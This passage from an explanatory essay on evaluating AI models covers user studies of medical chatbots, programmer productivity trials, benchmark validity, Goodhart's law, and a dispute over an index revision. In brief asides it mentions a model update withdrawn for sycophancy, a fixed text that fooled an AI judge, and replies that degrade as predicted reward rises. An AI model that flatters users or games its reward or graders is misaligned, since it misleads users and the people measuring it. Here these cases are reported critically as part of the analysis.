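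The equation shows why fixing only the first loss would not be enough. If users named a relevant condition only when the model had mentioned one, then they accepted a correct suggestion about half the time. If that rate stayed the same while better questions from the model raised the middle column of the table to 95%, about 48% of users would succeed, roughly the same as in the control group.

Exam-style tests did not reveal the problem. The models usually passed a set of medical licensing questions about the same conditions, and in several cases they scored above 80% where users scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with an AI playing the patient did not reveal it either. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than real people did. However, when Chang and colleagues trained a simulated user on real conversations,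 the correlation between its results on new questions and what people achieved with GPT-4o rose from 0.41 to 0.63.

The participants in the medical study were imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe them better or worse. Bean and colleagues collected the data in autumn 2024, so their figures don't show how people would do with Gemini 4 or GPT-6.

### What a model can repair by asking

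Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask questions, and a model can do the same. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 Fitbit app users who described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. The Google researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions of an assistant built on the company's Gemini model. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses.

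The four questioning versions were 27.57% more accurate on average. An answer counted as accurate if the model's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported getting from a clinician. Versions that asked the standard questions doctors learn were right 78% of the time, and versions that chose their own questions were right 72% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The versions differed only in their instructions, so a company can get some of the information users leave out by changing the instructions, without a better model.

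The comparison covers only people who reported a diagnosis, about one in eleven. It also measures only the model's list, not what people understood or did after reading it, so it shows that the first loss was repaired but not whether the second was.

The best current models seem good at asking for information they need. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in small teams made up of AI models and a scripted teammate. In one type of task, the teammate knows the deciding fact but doesn't realise it matters. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests, compared with 30% for open-weight models. No people took part, and a worried patient may be harder to question than a scripted teammate. But the result suggests the missing information in the medical study would be a smaller problem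 with a leading model today.

On the same benchmark, the models' overall teamwork scores had a correlation of 0.92 with Epoch AI's capability index, which is based on test scores, and 0.76 with their Arena scores, which are based on votes. Models of nearly equal capability still differed by up to 11 points in teamwork. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 76 across the eight kinds of teamwork and Claude Fable 5.1 about 66, although the index put them two points apart.

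Other losses depend more on the user. A model can order its suggestions and explain which symptom would distinguish them, but the user still has to decide whether to believe it. Some users also get better help than others. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people who were good at taking another's perspective got better replies from the AI, but people who were better at solving the problems alone did not. As a result, the people who performed best alone did not always perform best when everyone had AI.

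People in that study improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, and they also improved with a weak model and on questions it couldn't solve by itself. In a second dataset, where the AI gave advice without a conversation, people gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. Being able to question or redirect a model may help people get past its mistakes.

### When better models did help people more

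*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024) reports an experiment in which people worked faster and better with more capable models. With a model trained using ten times as much computing power, they finished translation tasks in 12.3% less time, and their work scored 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale. Translation may suit a chatbot unusually well, because the source text contains most of the information the task requires.

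The results were more mixed for broader office work. In a later paper also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. Having any model raised the average grade for their work from 3.3 to 3.9 out of seven. Each year of progress in the models cut the time per task by a further 8%.

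But the quality of people's finished work stayed about the same with newer models, even though the output of the models working alone improved steadily with computing power. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. Yet they had a reason to continue, because a grade of five or more doubled their pay and the average was well below that. Some may not have recognised which parts of the model's work were better than their own. A company choosing a model for such work might therefore save time before it saw better quality.

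*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) concludes that the people matter more to forecasting than the model's benchmark scores. In its main study, 26 teams of three forecast real events, and 14 of the teams had help from one of four models, ranging from a small Llama to Gemini 3 Pro. That leaves only three or four teams per model, too few to rule out a sizeable advantage for the better models.

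### Feeling faster and being faster

People are often poor judges of how much a model has helped them. The best-known evidence is a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

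The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted savings of nearly 40%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers estimated afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

The programmers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They also knew their projects very well, which left less for the AI to add, and much of what they knew was not written down where a model could read it. Some said working with AI took less effort, which could help explain why they felt faster and why many kept using Cursor. People may therefore keep using a tool that makes work easier even if it doesn't make them faster.

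That slowdown describes early 2025 and is out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time per task when AI was allowed:

| Programmers | Change in time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original group, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
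| New programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later ranges include zero, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some stayed out of the study. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The study therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helped most. It also paid participants a third as much as the first study did. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made their time hard to measure. METR calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement and is redesigning the study.

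Newer estimates are higher but less direct. In May, METR (2026) published a survey asking workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. They put it at 1.3 times in March 2025 and twice in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the first programmers' estimates had been. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. From that figure, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated in July that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output there, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

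Patients have similar difficulty judging medical answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. When physicians rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete and accurate, laypeople tended to find them harder to understand. With so few raters, this is only suggestive, but public votes might not reflect a difference that matters to people's health.

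Users' ratings can still identify the better product on average. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of instructions for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash among 802 US adults who were preparing to see a doctor. One set told the model little more than to stay on health topics and not give medical advice. The other guided it to gather background, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% felt prepared with the guided version, compared with 57.0% with the other. Clinicians who didn't know how the study worked also preferred the guided version, judging 67.2% of its conversations comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the other's.

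Yet the two groups' ratings of individual conversations were not significantly correlated. A patient who felt well prepared was not noticeably more likely to have had a conversation that a clinician considered thorough. Averaged over hundreds of ratings, both groups favored the same version, but one patient's satisfaction was little evidence of how good that patient's help had been. Few participants answered a follow-up survey two weeks later, so the study can't show whether the guided version led to better appointments.

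Even an accurate measure of one person's speed can miss the problems their work creates for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers were still getting more done with AI in May 2026. But the time spent reviewing code, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output.

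## What a single score leaves out

A single score for an AI model can mislead even if nobody has cheated and the arithmetic is right, just as a count of a programming team's output can mislead if it ignores bugs.

### Does the test measure what its name says?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure, such as reasoning. Nobody can observe reasoning directly, so researchers have to infer it from performance on tasks. GSM8K's school mathematics problems, for example, also require reading and arithmetic, so a low score alone doesn't show which of the three skills a model lacks.

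Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at six leading conferences. (Andrew Bean also led the study of medical advice.) They found weaknesses in nearly every paper:

| What the reviewers looked for | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The authors defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| The authors gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
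| The authors reported uncertainty or ran statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The tasks were complete real-world jobs | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas, such as harmlessness. In 12.3% of cases, all the tasks came from data that happened to be available. Such data can have hidden quirks. For example, a no-calculator exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle awkward ones.

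The review covers papers up to 2024 and excludes tests that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't cover most of the tests in today's Intelligence Index. The reviewers' judgements were also somewhat subjective. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, used models' results to check whether benchmarks measure what they claim to. Two reasoning benchmarks should rank models similarly, and more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 with usable results. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. Safety benchmarks that shared a label, such as bias, often barely agreed.

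A shared format, such as multiple choice or grading by an AI judge, predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests.

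Weak agreement between bias tests doesn't prove that any of them is bad, because there may be several kinds of bias, and a model can have one without another. If so, a single "bias score" would have no clear meaning.

### When a measure becomes a target

A valid test can become less informative once people use it to pick winners. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when someone uses them for control (*Embedded Agency*, 2019). Keith Hoskin later reworded the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it (*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, 2025). The usual version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

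That version is too strong. More precisely, a measure that tracks quality among ordinary models tracks it less well among models that someone has selected for high scores or trained to get them. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) starts from a simple equation:

M = G + ξ

A model's measured score depends on its true quality and on other factors. If true quality and the combined effect of the other factors are independent and normally distributed, part of the top scorer's lead comes from those other factors, as with private testing on Arena, but the top scorer is still the model most likely to have the highest true quality.

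The problem is much worse if the error ξ is usually small but occasionally huge. Suppose there are 1,000 models whose quality has a standard deviation of 10, and the score is exact except that ten random models have memorised part of the test and gain 40 points. The correlation between score and quality across all 1,000 models is still 0.93, so the test would look excellent in a study of them all. But about eight of the ten highest scorers have memorised part of the test, and those eight are on average only about three points better than a typical model. A customer who bought the leader would probably be disappointed.

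*Embedded Agency* lists four ways in which a measure can fail under pressure, following a scheme by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. All four occur in AI rankings:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The top scorer is partly lucky | The best of many equally good variants on Arena |
| Extremal | The link between score and quality breaks at extreme values | Replies that get worse as predicted reward keeps rising |
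| Causal | Developers change something that accompanies quality but doesn't produce it | Longer replies that contain nothing more |
| Adversarial | Someone deliberately fools the measure | The fixed text that beat AlpacaEval's judge |

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that the top of a ranking can be unreliable even when the rest is reliable. The study analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and estimated each one's general ability after adjusting for several sources of noise. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the original, and about 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there. But of the roughly 40 models in the top 1%, only one kept its place.

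Of the models in the bottom 1%, 64% stayed there. Ordinary noise should affect both ends of the ranking about equally, so something specific to the top, such as tuning for the leaderboard, may partly explain the difference. But a model that ranked high because it was outstanding at one kind of test would also drop in a ranking by general ability, even if it hadn't been tuned for the leaderboard.

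### How weights can reverse a ranking

Even perfect measurements don't settle which model is best if people value different things. Suppose two models have these scores:

| | Hard problems | Reliability | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| Model B | 70 | 75 | 80 |

With equal weights, B wins by 75 to 66.7. If hard problems count for 60% and the other two for 20% each, A wins by 76 to 73. The difference between the totals is

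S_A − S_B = 20w₁ − 15w₂ − 30w₃

where the *w*'s are the weights. If reliability and clarity share what is left equally, A moves ahead once hard problems count for more than about 53%.

Now suppose B scores 92 on hard problems instead of 70. The difference becomes

S_B − S_A = 2w₁ + 15w₂ + 30w₃

Weights can't be negative, so B wins under any weights. In general, the gap between two models is the sum of w_k(a_k − b_k) over all dimensions. If one model is ahead on every dimension, every term has the same sign and no weights can reverse the order. If each model is ahead on at least one, either can come out ahead, depending on the weights.

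A model that leads on every dimension also stays ahead when the scales change. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small step in a benchmark score can be a large step in capability, or the reverse. Stretching one test's scale can change a weighted total, but it doesn't change which model is ahead on that test.

The more tests two models are compared on, the less likely it is that one of them wins every test. If the models were equally good and their results on each test were independent, one or the other would win all of three tests 25% of the time, and all of nine tests 0.4% of the time. Real sweeps are more common than that because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

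### GPT-6 Astra's first week

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points on the Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and five below Claude Fable 5.1. A day later, Astra was four points above Sol on version 4.2 of the index. By 9 September, on version 4.3, it was six points above Sol and tied with Fable 5.1 for first at 53 points.

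Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. Version 4.2 dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the best models were already near the maximum score, and added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, the latter a test of reasoning over long professional documents. Version 4.3 added the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA. Astra led all four of these added tests except AA-Briefcase.

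The published weights show roughly where Astra's six-point gain over Sol came from. In the table, the score for avoiding hallucinations is assumed to be 100% minus the hallucination rate.

| Test | Weight | Astra's lead over Sol | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding hallucinations | 5% | 41 points | +2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 19 points | +1.9 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | 9 points | +0.4 |
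| GDP.pdf | 10% | 4 points | +0.4 |
| Factual accuracy | 10% | 4 points | +0.4 |

Two tests with a combined weight of 15% account for about two thirds of Astra's gain. Astra also improved by about 90 points on AA-Briefcase overall, but Sol still led every model, including Astra, on that test's measure of presentation quality.

Astra also scored about 45 points lower than its predecessor, Sol, on GDPval-AA, which covers work from 44 occupations. If the scale works like Arena's, Sol's work would win about 56% of direct comparisons with Astra's. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1, so it may have stopped while its work could still be improved. Someone who mainly wants polished office documents could reasonably rank Sol above Astra.

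Critics in an online discussion suspected that Artificial Analysis had adjusted the index to match existing opinion. They argued that a tie between Astra and Sol looked embarrassing because users and other benchmarks had rated Astra well above Sol. A more general objection was that testers who re-examine their method only after a surprising result tend to correct the errors that caused the surprise and leave the others.

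Artificial Analysis gave different reasons. When it announced version 4.2, the company said it had been planning and building parts of version 5 for months, and had held back updates to keep the index stable during recent launches. Models were improving so quickly that it no longer wanted to wait, and it also wanted more realistic tasks and more secret test data. In its announcement of version 4.3, it added that each change "stands on its own merits".

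The new tests are hard to explain as a favour to OpenAI, because Anthropic's models led AA-Briefcase, the test with the largest weight. But months of planning don't explain why the changes arrived the day after Astra's launch, and the company behind the index still chose which parts of version 5 to bring forward. A fixed schedule for revisions would remove most of the suspicion. If users' impressions influenced the timing or the choice of tests, the index's closer agreement with those impressions afterwards is not independent evidence that the index or the impressions were right.

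Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's own figures for Astra also changed. On launch day, the company's announcement gave Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, and by the next day 4.2% again. Fable 5.1's score on a very hard mathematics test went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model version, the surrounding software and the run.

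OpenAI and Artificial Analysis report hallucination rates of 4.2% and 51% for the same model. OpenAI's figure comes from an internal test, and Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who worked on *AI Cartography*, told Forlini that the test's documentation didn't even give the number of questions. Breaking a single score into its components helps only if readers can find out what each component measures.

### One general ability or several?

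A single score loses little information if models that do well on one test do well on all of them. In Epoch AI's collection of results, the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. These figures are high partly because some benchmarks cover models released years apart, and a recent model beats a very old one at almost everything.

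Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for the patterns behind such correlations. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among models, then the next-best sum that is uncorrelated with the first. The first sum captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly similar, so it behaves like a measure of general ability.

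The next component was only borderline significant. It gave positive weights to tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the opposite end, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

A large general component may exist because one underlying ability improves everything, or because developers work separately on many skills, since customers want them all. Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude were especially strong at software engineering, so chance is an unlikely explanation.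 The weakness in mathematics had nearly disappeared by Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The size of the general component is uncertain. Epoch AI filled in missing results using the scores of similar models, which could make models look more uniform than they are. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier analysis found a single factor and another found three. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) estimates that the leading component's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% to 64% when reasoning models arrived, but those figures come from groups of eight and four models, too few to establish a trend.

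*AI Cartography* also found a strong general factor and a possible trade-off. With general ability accounted for, models tuned to follow instructions did better on an instruction-following test but worse on a test of reasoning about stories. Averaging the scores would partly cancel these two effects.

General ability also explains less of the difference between the leading models, whose general scores are close. These analyses use results from capability tests, so they can't show whether a generally able model writes clearly or treats users well.

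### Alternatives to a single total

The easiest alternative to produce is a profile, which lists a model's results separately, because evaluators already have the figures. Astra's case shows that a profile can reveal losses that a total hides. The extra work falls mainly on readers, who have to decide which results matter to them and interpret noisier numbers. If nine tests have equal and independent errors, the error of their average is a third of the error of each test. Desai and colleagues' results also suggest that separate labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not stand for separate abilities.

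Separate boards by task make the choice easier for someone who knows what job they need done. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes how the group builds scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch AI keeps D and α from its general index and finds the C that best fits the model's results in one field. A mathematics score of 160 beside a general score of 155 means that the model does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general score of 160.

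Claude has repeatedly done well in software engineering, which is good evidence that separate leaderboards for each field capture lasting differences. Arena's text and front-end leaderboards also have different leaders. The main drawback of separate leaderboards is that they need more data. Epoch AI needs at least two benchmarks in a field to score a model, and it had to add 34 benchmarks to cover cybersecurity. Dividing the same number of votes among ten leaderboards would make each margin of error about three times as wide.

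Companies can also run A/B tests in their products with limits on errors, flattery and unsafe actions. A company would reject any version that exceeds a limit, then choose the one people prefer from the rest. Unlike with a weighted total, extra approval can't make up for too much harm. AutomationBench-AA similarly gives zero to any workflow with a forbidden action.

The GPT-4o update is the best argument for such limits, since the new version did better in an A/B test but OpenAI soon withdrew it. But it doesn't prove that a limit would have worked, because the company would first have needed a good measure of sycophancy. Rare harms are also hard to detect. Reliably detecting a rise from one serious failure in 10,000 conversations to two would take about 235,000 conversations with each version. Some users would get the worse version during the experiment, and outsiders can't run it at all.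 Developers could also start training models to pass the harm checks, which could make the checks less reliable as measures of harm, as Goodhart's law predicts.

Individuals and companies can test models on their own tasks. A law firm might save 50 real requests, run two models on them with the settings its staff will use, and have lawyers grade the results without knowing which model produced them. This largely solves the problem of validity, because the test uses the firm's real work. Bean and colleagues argue that a small, well-chosen set of tasks can be more valid than a larger one. Developers also can't easily train on questions the firm has never published.

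The drawback is the time needed for grading, which limits the number of tasks. Suppose both models succeed or both fail on 35 of the 50 requests. One of them would have to win at least 12 of the other 15 for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so the test can detect only large differences. That may be enough for a firm deciding whether to pay several times as much for one of the models. The firm should include difficult and unusual requests as well as routine ones, repeat some of them to check reliability, and rerun the set whenever the supplier changes the model or its default settings.
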